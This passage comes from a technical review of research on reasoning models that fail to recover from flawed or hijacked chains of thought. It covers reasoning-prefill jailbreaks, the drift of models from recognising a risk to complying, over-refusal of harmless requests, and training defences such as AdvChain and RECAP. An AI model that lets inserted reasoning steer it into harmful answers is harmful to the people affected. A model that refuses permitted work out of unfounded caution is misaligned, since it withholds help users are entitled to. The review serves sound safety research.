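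A bad start can also lower a model's accuracy when the model wrote it. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took a model's wrong solutions to competition problems it sometimes got right, and made the same model continue from the first 15% of each. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 points, for QwQ-32B as well as for smaller models. The test used only ten problems per model, but the result makes it hard to blame the drop in accuracy after bad starts entirely on text the model didn't write.

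Skill at mathematics does not predict recovery either. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) distracted each of 15 open models with part of the model's own reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that every model could otherwise solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at ordinary mathematics, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

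### Swapping the first 200 words

Yang's safety test used a harmful request unrelated to the user's question. Peng and colleagues studied the more natural case, where the inserted thinking is about the user's actual request. Before developing RECAP, their training method, they ran a diagnostic experiment on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They saved the first 200 words of one model's thinking on each request, had another model continue from them, and used GPT-4o to judge the final answer.

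The figures are safety scores. The words came from the least safe of five DeepSeek distilled models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the safest, which has 32 billion.

| Model that continues | Its own thinking throughout | Start from the least safe model | Start from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
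| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

According to the paper, the unsafe start lowers the safety score of the other four DeepSeek models by 36.4% on average, and the safe start raises it by 91.7%. In percentage points, the average changes are similar, a drop of 21 points and a rise of 20. The percentages differ so much because they are averages of relative changes, (new score − old score) / old score, which can be enormous when the old score is very low. The 1.5B model's rise from 14.0 to 51.1 is 265%, while the other three rises are 77%, 23% and 2%, which average 34%.

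When the two source models continued from their own first 200 words, their scores moved by only 0.7 and 2.2 points, so interrupting and restarting a model does little by itself. The effect depends on whose thinking the model continues. The 32B model, the safest of the five when left alone, lost 37 points when it continued another model's thinking. This was the largest drop of the five, and it left the 32B model below the 8B and 14B models given the same text.

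Qwen3-4B comes from a different family and had a different training recipe. Its safety score fell from 95.2 to 84.4 even with the "safest" start, which suggests that unfamiliar text can make a model less safe regardless of its content. But Qwen3-4B may simply have followed bad starts. Although it was the safest of its family, the DeepSeek 32B model that supplied them still answered more than a quarter of the requests unsafely, so many of its starts were probably bad.

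The paper's over-refusal results favour this second explanation. On the harmless questions in XSTest, Qwen3-4B's helpfulness score rose from 84.0 to 93.2 when it continued from the 32B model's thinking. When the 32B model continued from Qwen3-4B's thinking, its score fell from 97.2 to 88.0. If unfamiliar text were harmful in itself, it probably wouldn't make Qwen3-4B more helpful. Each model seems instead to have picked up some of the other's general tendency to comply or refuse. A test using only starts from which the 32B model had gone on to a safe answer could settle the matter.

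Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 500 mathematics problems. When the four other models continued from starts written by the 1.5B model, their accuracy fell by 1.0 to 7.0 points, and the 32B model again lost the most. Starts from the 32B model raised every model's accuracy to between 91% and 92%, including that of the 1.5B model, which scored 77.8% on its own. For easy problems, some of those starts may already have contained most of the solution.

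The losses in mathematics are much smaller than the 21 points lost on safety, partly because fewer of the starts were bad. The 1.5B model that wrote the starts solves 78% of the mathematics problems, but only 14% of its answers to harmful requests were safe. If all the losses came from starts that had led the 1.5B model itself to fail, then every 100 bad starts led to about 16 fewer correct answers in mathematics and about 25 fewer safe answers in the safety test. This very rough calculation suggests that models recover somewhat better in mathematics, but by much less than the raw scores imply.

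### From a safe start to a harmful answer

In Yang's and Peng's safety experiments, the researchers supplied the bad start. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a fine-tuning method, but it begins by measuring how reasoning deteriorates when a model goes wrong on its own. The paper tests DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and STAR-1-7B, a version of that model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of careful reasoning about safety.

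Zhu and colleagues collected the models' thinking on harmful requests from WildJailbreak and split it into steps at the blank lines. GPT-4o rated each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). Average scores began below 1.5, as the models worked out what the user wanted, and often passed 4 in the last steps. For harmless requests that the models ended up refusing, GPT-4o rated helpfulness instead. The average began above 4.5 and often dropped below 2 in the second half, as a minor safety concern grew into a refusal. They call this the snowball effect.

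The team kept only harmful cases whose early steps scored 2 or less and whose final answer a guard model judged harmful, and it filtered the refusals in a similar way. This selection guaranteed the rise from safe to harmful, so the curves show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

The gradual slope could also be misleading. If ten chains of thought each jumped straight from 1 to 5, but at different points, their average would still climb smoothly. "Snowball" implies that small errors grow step by step, but the average curve could look the same if each chain changed direction suddenly. The difference matters for training because a sudden turn gives the model one clear moment to catch, while a slow drift may never contain an obviously bad step.

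*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) independently describes failures in which a model first recognises that a request is harmful, then overrides that judgement in its reasoning. This makes the pattern more likely to be real, and the pattern fits a change of direction in the reasoning at least as well as a slow accumulation of errors.

Zhu and colleagues also took 150 requests that the 7B model had refused and had a stronger model rewrite the 7B model's reasoning so that it began to lean towards helping. When the 7B model continued from the rewritten text, it gave a harmful answer 74.7% of the time. STAR-1-7B, which had conventional safety training, did so 54.7% of the time, although it answered only 6.0% of plain StrongREJECT requests harmfully. The training had made the model much safer when it started its own reasoning, but helped far less once the reasoning was already going wrong.

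### What the training left out

The research groups give similar explanations for these failures. Zhu and colleagues blame fine-tuning on examples whose reasoning is safe throughout, with no mistakes to recover from. Peng and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer and rarely begins from a misleading start. Qi and colleagues had given a similar explanation for chat models a year earlier.

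Tsui's counts show that reasoning datasets contain many corrections, so the models can't literally have seen only good starts. A model learns from these datasets to find a slip in its algebra, but it seems to get little practice at noticing that its whole line of thinking is about the wrong problem, or that it shouldn't be solving the problem at all. This would explain the 29 failed responses in which Yang's 70B model checked its work without noticing this kind of error.

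It may also explain why mathematics helps so little with safety. A wrong step in mathematics often leads to a contradiction that the model can notice, but a harmful plan can be coherent and do exactly what the user asked, so a model that checks only for errors may find nothing wrong with it.

Li and Goyal offer some of the more direct evidence that training is responsible for poor recovery. In their controlled experiments, students distilled from a teacher with poor recovery also recovered poorly, even when every training example came from the teacher's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning improved recovery after further supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained a model from the beginnings of its own failed solutions. The model became better at recovering from misleading early reasoning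 in mathematics, as one would expect if models had lacked practice. But Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time without such training, so training on deliberately bad starts can't be the only way to learn recovery, at least in mathematics.

### Larger models

The evidence on whether larger models are worse at recovering is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that they were worse at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, but von Recum and colleagues found the reverse. The 32B model lost heavily in Peng's experiment, but that is only one model, and the 7B model had the second-largest relative loss. Training seems to matter more than size. AM-Thinking-32B and Qwen3-32B are the same size and about equally good at mathematics, but in Li and Goyal's test they recovered 33.4% and 71.8% of the time.

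The safety experiments also covered a narrow range of models. The largest model was 70B in Yang's study and 32B in Peng's, and Zhu's step-by-step ratings came from two 7B models. Most were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had little safety training to pass on. Yang and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders can't write into those models' thinking. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested a larger open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and found that it mostly rejected harmful requests even when its reasoning already contained harmful text, though it remained vulnerable in other ways.

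## 2025: Fine-tuning on reasoning that goes wrong and is corrected

Reasoning models may fail to turn back because their training examples are safe from start to finish. An obvious remedy is to train them on examples that go wrong and recover. Zhu and colleagues tried this in September 2025. They first traced how a model's reasoning slides into compliance or needless refusal, then built AdvChain, a set of 1,000 reasoning chains that each contain a mistake and its correction, and fine-tuned small reasoning models on it. A month later, another group published Chain-of-Guardrails, in which the model repairs its own unsafe reasoning.

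### Writing a mistake into a good chain

AdvChain starts from the training data for STAR-1, the conventionally trained model whose reasoning Zhu and colleagues hijacked in more than half of their attempts. That data pairs harmful requests with safe reasoning and a refusal, and a companion set pairs harmless requests with helpful reasoning and an answer. A stronger language model, the teacher, then edits each chain of reasoning.

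For a harmful request, the teacher picks a point where a change of mind would read naturally. There it inserts a "temptation", a passage that makes excuses for the request and begins to consider how to fulfil it. Next it writes a correction that names the danger, rebuts the excuse and steers back towards refusing. Then the original reasoning resumes. If the original chain has steps c₁ to cₙ and the insertion comes after step k, the new chain is

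c₁ … cₖ, temptation, correction, cₖ₊₁ … cₙ

The teacher can smooth the joins, and the final answer is still a refusal. For a harmless request, the teacher inserts a "hesitation" instead, which misreads the request as dangerous and decides to refuse. The correction recognises the false alarm, and the chain goes on to a helpful answer. An invented sample of each kind, in outline:

| Part of the sample | Harmful request: breaking into a house | Harmless request: killing a Python process |
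|---|---|---|
| Original opening | Works out what the user wants and notes the risk of burglary | Works out that the user wants to stop a program |
| Inserted mistake | Guesses that the user owns the house and starts planning an answer | Takes "kill" as a sign of violence and decides to refuse |
| Inserted correction | Notes that nothing supports the guess and that a burglar could use the answer | Notes that a process is a running program, so nobody is at risk |
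| Rest of the original | Concludes that it should refuse | Recalls how to stop a process |
| Final answer | Refuses | Explains how to stop the process |

The final set has 800 samples of the first kind and 200 of the second. Training makes five passes through it in batches of 128, which is only about 40 updates.

Training maximises the log-probability of the entire chain and the answer, given the request. For a harmful request, this is a sum of four terms:

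log P(opening | request)
+ log P(temptation | request, opening)
+ log P(correction | request, opening, temptation)
+ log P(remaining steps and answer | everything before)

The third term trains the model to recover, but the second trains it to write the temptation. The masked recovery examples of 2024 avoided this by leaving the harmful text out of the loss.

This could matter because a model that goes wrong on its own must first start making excuses and then fail to turn back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts making excuses for 20% of harmful requests and fails to turn back in 75% of those cases, so it answers 15% of the requests harmfully. If training cuts the failure rate to 10% but raises the rate of excuses to 80%, the model still answers 8% of the requests harmfully, compared with 2% if the rate of excuses had stayed the same. A test that inserts an excuse into the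 model's reasoning can't detect the rise in excuses, because every attempt already starts with one.

### How well AdvChain worked

The main test of recovery used the 150 hijacked prefixes described earlier. The table compares versions of DeepSeek's 7B model, including RealSafe-R1, which was trained conventionally on 15 times as much data. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Harmful answers, hijacked prefixes | Harmful answers, SafeUnlearning jailbreaks | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | Refusals, XSTest harmless questions |
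|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, no further training | 74.67 | 45.35 | 26.00 | 16.80 |
| STAR-1 | 54.67 | 28.05 | 17.33 | 42.00 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 14.67 | 8.14 | 4.80 | 66.40 |
| AdvChain | 9.33 | 9.30 | 9.00 | 18.00 |

AdvChain's advantage over STAR-1 on hijacked prefixes is far too large to be due to chance. AdvChain also gave fewer harmful answers than RealSafe-R1 (14 against 22), but that difference could easily be chance. The clearer difference between those two is in over-refusal, since RealSafe-R1 refused two thirds of the harmless questions and AdvChain refused barely more than the original model did.

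The hijacking test is weaker evidence about unseen hijacks than these figures suggest. A teacher model produced both the training samples and the test prefixes by writing a turn towards compliance into safe chains. Models trained with AdvChain may have learned to recognise that sort of turn, or even the teacher's way of writing it. The result also depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B, the same prefixes drew harmful answers 30.00% of the time before training, 12.67% after STAR-1's training and 8.67% after AdvChain's, a difference of only six answers between the two methods.

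The jailbreak prompts are better evidence that the training generalises, because other researchers wrote them and they don't insert anything into the model's reasoning. AdvChain beat STAR-1 on both sets for all four models. RealSafe-R1 still did better than AdvChain on four of the five tests that used ordinary harmful requests or jailbreaks with the 7B model. This would fit with AdvChain having become good at correcting harmful reasoning but more likely to start justifying harmful requests, though RealSafe-R1's extra data and readiness to refuse explain the result equally well.

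The refusal figures are rough because Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. On the hijacking test, the original model scored 74.67% for harmful answers and 35.33% for refusals, so at least a tenth of its responses counted as both. The gap between 18% and 66% is too wide for this error to explain, but it is less clear that the hesitation samples caused it. STAR-1's 1,000 examples cover harmful requests, while a fifth of AdvChain's cover harmless ones, and adding ordinary helpful examples might also have reduced over-refusal.

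Zhu and colleagues varied the mix while keeping the total at 1,000 samples. More temptation samples made attacks less successful, and more hesitation samples made the model refuse fewer harmless requests. This shows a trade-off between the two kinds of sample, but isolating the effect of the corrections would require a version with plain helpful chains. The team also never started a model from a hijacked refusal of a harmless request, so it directly tested only one of the two recoveries.

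Mathematics and coding scores changed little. The 7B model's score rose from 92.80% to 93.40% on 500 mathematics problems, but fell from 51.30% to 49.33% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 37.60% to 36.50% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B lost between 0.6 and 1.9 points on the same three tests.

### Chain-of-Guardrails: repairing the model's own reasoning

AdvChain's mistakes come from a teacher, so the model might never make them itself. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* avoids this by starting from the model's own output. The researchers collected 15,000 harmful requests, had Qwen3 models respond, and split each chain of thought into three parts: noticing the risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond.

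They then classified the reasoning that had led the model to help. In an analysis of five models' responses to WildJailbreak, the model most often decided that a warning would make the answer acceptable (57% to 59% of such cases). In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent. In the rest, contradictory logic in the prompt confused it.

The classification determines the repair instructions, and the model itself writes the new text. There are two kinds of repair. Safety Recomposition keeps the part where the model notices the risk and rewrites the analysis and the decision, so the finished chain has no mistake. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole faulty chain and appends a self-check that revisits the faulty steps. In both cases, the model then writes a final answer from the repaired chain, and the researchers fine-tune the model on about 14,000 such examples.

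The next table gives average attack success on five tests (lower is better) and average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and coding (higher is better). SafeKey is an earlier method that strengthens the safety signal at a key sentence in the reasoning.

| Training | 8B: attacks / accuracy (%) | 14B: attacks / accuracy (%) | 32B: attacks / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.72 / 81.28 | 36.28 / 83.60 | 39.81 / 85.77 |
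| STAR-1 | 16.16 / 79.57 | 17.41 / 79.63 | 14.88 / 76.95 |
| SafeKey | 9.40 / 73.48 | 8.05 / 75.17 | 9.61 / 75.00 |
| Safety Backtrack | 11.48 / 80.78 | 8.71 / 83.34 | 9.88 / 83.57 |
| Safety Recomposition | 11.46 / 79.89 | 8.00 / 83.21 | 6.13 / 84.91 |

Both repairs give about the same safety as SafeKey and keep much more of the model's ability, probably in part because the training text is mostly in the model's own style. On hard science questions, STAR-1's training shortened the 8B model's average output from 7,554 tokens to 3,449, while Safety Backtrack shortened it only to 6,540. The researchers did not test for over-refusal, which is a serious omission because the method trains only on harmful requests.

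The comparison between the two repairs fits poorly with the theory behind AdvChain. Safety Recomposition shows the model no mistakes to recover from, yet it matched Safety Backtrack on the 8B model and did better on the two larger models. Clean reasoning worked at least as well as corrected reasoning on ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks, as long as the model had written it. Safety Backtrack should do better when the reasoning has already gone wrong, but the researchers didn't start either version from a flawed prefix.

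### What training on the mistake costs

Safety Backtrack leaves the faulty reasoning out of the loss, but the researchers also trained a version of the 8B model with that reasoning included in the loss. This comes closest to a direct test of AdvChain's choice. The figures are attack success rates.

| Test | No training (%) | Loss on self-check and answer only (%) | Loss on the whole chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
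| Sorry-Bench, direct harmful requests | 45.45 | 16.14 | 23.64 |
| StrongREJECT | 13.62 | 1.45 | 5.37 |
| WildJailbreak | 38.80 | 8.00 | 22.40 |
| Automatically rewritten jailbreaks | 81.71 | 26.83 | 59.76 |

Training on the whole chain lost roughly half of the improvement on WildJailbreak and more than half on the rewritten jailbreaks. AdvChain probably loses less, because its mistake is a short passage inside otherwise safe reasoning. The original reasoning in a Backtrack chain ends in a decision to comply, so an unmasked loss trains the model mostly on reasoning that goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues report no masked version, so how much AdvChain loses is unknown.

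A model may benefit from learning to consider the wrong course. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats harmful reasoning as useful when it helps a model explore an ambiguous request and reach the right answer. Its measurements suggest that current models seldom reason this way. Their thinking usually stays safe, and when it turns harmful, the answer tends to become more harmful too. A model trained on AdvChain's full chains might learn to consider helping before it decides. The drawback is harmful text in its thinking, which Zhu and colleagues didn't measure because they judged only the final answer.

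Such text is common even without this training. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the 7B DeepSeek model's thinking and answers separately on StrongREJECT. Both were unsafe in 52.1% of responses, and only the thinking was unsafe in another 25.2%. So when its thinking was unsafe, the model still gave a safe answer about a third of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because GPT-4o judged 90% of answers correctly but only 85% of thinking texts when checked against five human annotators.

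### Preferring an earlier correction

Preference training offers another way to teach the correction without teaching the mistake. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same request x, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose both responses begin with the same flawed passage f. Each log-probability is then log π(f|x) plus the log-probability of what follows, and the terms for f cancel in the subtraction. The loss compares only the two continuations, so it has the effect of a mask without anyone applying one.

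*SaRO* (2025) uses DPO to make a model reconsider sooner. It found that models given complex harmful requests tend to reason towards being helpful without reflecting on safety. It used GPT-4o to add a safety reflection at each step of such reasoning, and every response that contains a reflection ends in a safe answer. DPO then favors the response that reflects earlier, so turning back after the second step is preferred to turning back after the fifth. If the two responses come from the same chain, their first two steps are identical and cancel in the DPO loss. The training also includes general preference data on helpfulness to keep the model useful.

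Unlike AdvChain's loss, this one distinguishes early recovery from late recovery. The rule could also encourage a model to raise safety concerns in its first sentence whatever the request, so the helpfulness data is important for preventing this.

Yun and colleagues go further and penalise the unsafe thinking itself. They sample five responses to each harmful request, and a judge scores the thinking and the answer separately from 1 to 5. Training raises the probability of responses with better scores on each part. It also uses a joint score, which is the lower of the two. A response that scores 2 for its thinking and 5 for its answer gets credit for the safe answer, but its joint score is 2. The training reduced unsafe content in both the thinking and the answers of three reasoning models.

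The joint score conflicts with AdvChain, whose model responses deliberately include a temptation. If the judge marks that passage as unsafe, Yun's training would discourage the pattern that AdvChain's would reinforce. The choice between them depends partly on whether the thinking is private. If nobody else reads it, straying and then recovering does little harm, though a model that never strays doesn't need to recover.

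### Does the model learn to recover, or to write "wait"?

All of these methods train the model to imitate corrections whose author knew that something was wrong. AdvChain's teacher inserted the mistake that it corrected, and Chain-of-Guardrails tells the model writing the correction which kind of error to look for. The trained model gets no such help, so it might learn the wording of a correction without learning when it needs one or how to complete it.

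McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) produced something close to this outcome in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, although not in a safety task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on scripted responses that begin off topic, admit the error and then answer properly, computing the loss only on the correction. They then pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activations while it wrote. The more scripted corrections the training data contained, the more often the model stopped and started again, but the share of new attempts that improved on the first stayed flat.

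The interference continued while the model tried to correct itself, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it learned only the form of self-correction and not the ability. In a separate experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic openings to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When it corrected itself, it succeeded about 95% of the time without interference and about 50% of the time with it. The 8B model's flat success rate may therefore partly reflect a limit that training on examples could not have raised. They also tried only one training recipe.

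Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found a similar gap in mathematics. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B and 8B, had another model mark the error, and had a copy of the original model write a correction while it could see the worked solution. Training on these corrections made the models better at predicting corrections to unseen problems. But when the models had to continue from an error themselves, they solved fewer problems than models trained for the same number of updates with the researchers' ordinary method. Training only on corrections also lowered the 4B model's accuracy on five competition tests by 7.25 points. The experiment used only 25 and 20 held-out problems, and the models could already solve 86% to 92% of them, so there was little room to improve.

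Another experiment suggests why such corrections may be poor training data. With the worked solution available, the original models recovered from errors much more often, but they recognised only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty passages as faulty. They could reach the right answer by following the solution, without finding the mistake. A student model trained to imitate these corrections may therefore learn little about detecting errors.

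Safety training in general is prone to this kind of superficial learning. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can tie refusals to sensitive words and to the formatting around a user's message. When they removed the formatting but kept the request, the models became less safe. They didn't study corrections, but a model could presumably learn to correct itself in response to familiar phrasing in a similar way.

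Other evidence is more encouraging. Tsui's fine-tuning improved correction in mathematics, where the model already had the knowledge it needed, even though most of the training examples came from other subjects. *REFLECTOR* (2026), which describes training in step-by-step safety reflection, reports gains of 5.65 points on school mathematics and 9.96 on a test of language understanding with misleading inputs, but only 0.95 on a broad knowledge test. It attributes the gains to the model learning to check and revise its reasoning, which it says helps most in tasks with intermediate steps. That explanation fits less well with a gain of 3.93 points on short factual questions, which have few steps to check.

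Imitation seems to work best when the model has the necessary knowledge but fails to act on it, which may often be the case in safety. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers to WildJailbreak came after the model had recognised the risk. A few hundred examples might well be enough to teach such a model to stick to a judgement it has already made, whereas in mathematics it would have to discover a hidden error.

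AdvChain's results are consistent with this. The model could have passed the hijacking test by learning to refuse after a sudden turn towards compliance written in the teacher's style. It can't have passed just by writing "wait" and then complying, because the test counted safe final answers. Zhang and colleagues' objection to fixed examples also applies here. Testing the model on hijacks written by an unrelated author, with both harmful and harmless requests, would show how far AdvChain's recovery depends on a familiar cue.

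## 2025: Reinforcement learning from deliberately flawed prefixes

In October 2025, Peng and colleagues published RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling). They start a model's reasoning with a flawed prefix, have the model continue from it many times, and reinforce the continuations that end in a good answer, so the method needs no scripted corrections. The details below follow a 2026 revision of the paper.

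### Making the prefixes

For harmful requests, the prefixes come from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which often complies with them. It writes five chains of thought for each request, and the guard model LlamaGuard labels each one safe or unsafe. The researchers keep one labeled unsafe. If all five are labeled safe, they keep the one that LlamaGuard rates least likely to be safe. They cut the chain off after 500 words.

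LlamaGuard checks the chain before it is cut, so a prefix may sometimes end before its reasoning turns harmful. But the prefixes are long for this task. After RECAP training, the 14B model in the experiments averaged only 262 tokens of thinking, about 200 words, on StrongREJECT's requests.

For harmless requests, the prefix has to lean towards refusing. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the same 7B model on the harmful requests in STAR-1, which made it so cautious that it often refused even harmless requests. They took the prefixes from its reasoning about harmless requests.

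The researchers make all the prefixes before training, so the prefixes stay the same while the model changes. Zhang and colleagues object to this, as they do to fixed examples in supervised fine-tuning, and add that the model's mistakes change during training.

### What the training maximises

RECAP uses DAPO, an algorithm that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced for mathematics in *DAPO* (2025). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training then increases

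J(θ) = E[ (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · Aᵢ ) ]

where the advantage Aᵢ compares each response with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters |
| E | The average over prompts, some with a prefix and some without, and over the groups of responses to them |
| G | The number of responses in a group, which is 16 in RECAP |
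| i | The number of a response within its group, from 1 to G |
| t | The position of a token in the response, starting from the first token after the prefix, or from the first token if there is no prefix |
| N | The total number of tokens the model itself wrote in the group |
| Rᵢ | The reward for the final answer of response i |
| ρᵢₜ | The token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it |
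| clip(a, b, c) | The number a, kept between b and c |
| ε_low, ε_high | The clipping limits, 0.2 and 0.28 |

The ratio ρ starts at 1. If a response has a positive advantage, making its tokens more likely increases J, but only until ρ reaches 1.28. If the advantage is negative, making them less likely increases J until ρ falls to 0.8. These limits keep a single group of responses from changing the model too much.

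Earlier algorithms typically used 0.2 for both limits. *DAPO* raised the upper one because it mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The higher limit could matter for recovery, since a word such as "But" may be very unlikely after 500 words of harmful planning. If a token starts at 0.01 and rises by the maximum ten times in a row, it reaches about 0.06 under the old limit and 0.12 under the new one.

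The group-relative advantage comes from an earlier algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Before GRPO, the usual approach was to train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose the prefix contains part of a plan for a guide to building a botnet, and the model writes four continuations. It abandons the plan and declines in the first, but completes the guide in the other three. If a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one gets 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

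mean = (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

standard deviation = √( (0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 4 ) ≈ 0.433

advantage of the recovery = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of each failure = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

This calculation divides by the group size inside the square root, as does the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models. Dividing by three there instead would give +1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

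Every token in the first continuation gets the same +1.73, whether it belongs to filler or to the sentence where the reasoning turned back, because the method doesn't identify which words mattered. Over many groups, filler should appear about as often in failures as in recoveries, so its positive and negative updates roughly cancel, while the words that lead to safe answers become more likely.

If only one response in a RECAP group of 16 recovers, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight recover, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a rare recovery counts for much more than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias towards groups whose rewards vary little. It adds that leaving out the division would reduce the weight of prompts with a few successes among many failures. Those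 are some of the most useful prompts for recovery training.

### Why the update leaves out the prefix

The ratio ρ assumes that the model being trained wrote each token, but another model wrote the prefix. Some prefix tokens may be very improbable for the model being trained, and updating on them can make training unstable. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar method for mathematics, excludes prefix tokens from its updates for this reason.

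A second problem, noted in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), is that the prefix would receive the same advantage as whatever followed it. In the worked example, the successful response contains both the harmful plan and the recovery, so giving the whole response an advantage of +1.73 would reinforce both.

In RECAP, this second problem would partly correct itself. All the continuations in a group share one prefix and their advantages sum to zero, so in the first update the one push of +1.73 on the prefix would cancel the three of −0.58. The pushes no longer cancel once clipping removes the positive one and leaves the negative ones, or under GRPO, which gives tokens in short responses more weight than tokens in long ones. Leaving the prefix out avoids the problem in every case. It also keeps the prefix out of N, where hundreds of extra tokens would dilute the update on a short continuation.

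### When no continuation recovers

If all four continuations had complied, every reward would be 0, equal to the mean, so the model would learn nothing from the prefix. The same would be true if all four had recovered. In both cases the formula gives 0/0, which the software has to treat as zero.

DAPO discards such groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Otherwise, most prompts in a batch could contribute nothing, and its updates would be noisier. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time, and this one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain.

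Large groups make hard prefixes more useful. If each continuation has a 5% chance of recovering, all of them fail 81% of the time in a group of four and 44% of the time in a group of 16. Peng and colleagues make only one pass through the prompts, so if a prefix comes up before the model can recover from it, the model doesn't see it again.

All this assumes a reward of exactly 0 or 1, but RECAP's main experiments use a graded safety score. Four harmful answers might score 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their advantages are again +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the rest, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. The least harmful answer is reinforced as strongly as a real recovery would be. This may help training, or it may only amplify noise in the guard model's scores.

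RECAP discards a group if every reward is above a threshold or if every reward is exactly zero. Small differences in reward can therefore affect training when all the answers in a group are bad, but not when they are all good.

### Prompts, rewards and models

Peng and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, on 5,000 prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Source | Prefix | Reward |
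|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | BeaverTails | Unsafe thinking, for half | Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, gives the answer a graded safety score |
| Harmless requests that models tend to refuse | 1,000 | STAR-1 | Fearful thinking, for half | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 if unclear and 1 for helping |
| Mathematics problems | 3,000 | GSM8K and MATH | None | Software checks the final answer |

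About a fifth of the prompts therefore start from a flawed prefix. At 16 responses per prompt, one pass produces 80,000, not counting discarded groups. Generating the unsafe prefixes takes at most 5,000 more responses, so they add little computation.

The main comparison is with plain DAPO, which uses the same prompts and rewards but no prefixes. RECAP was safer on nearly every test, including jailbreaks that don't insert text into the model's reasoning. Most of these tests were judged by GPT-4o rather than by the guard model used in training.

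### How many prefixes, and how long

Peng and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the 8B model to find out which choices matter. They left out the mathematics and added prefixes only to harmful requests. The first three columns of results show the percentage of safe answers, and the last two show the percentage of helpful answers, so higher is better throughout.

| Training | StrongREJECT, harmful openings | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
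|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| Prefix on 25% of harmful requests | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| On 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| On 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| On 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Prefixes of 100 words | 93.0 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
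| 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 |

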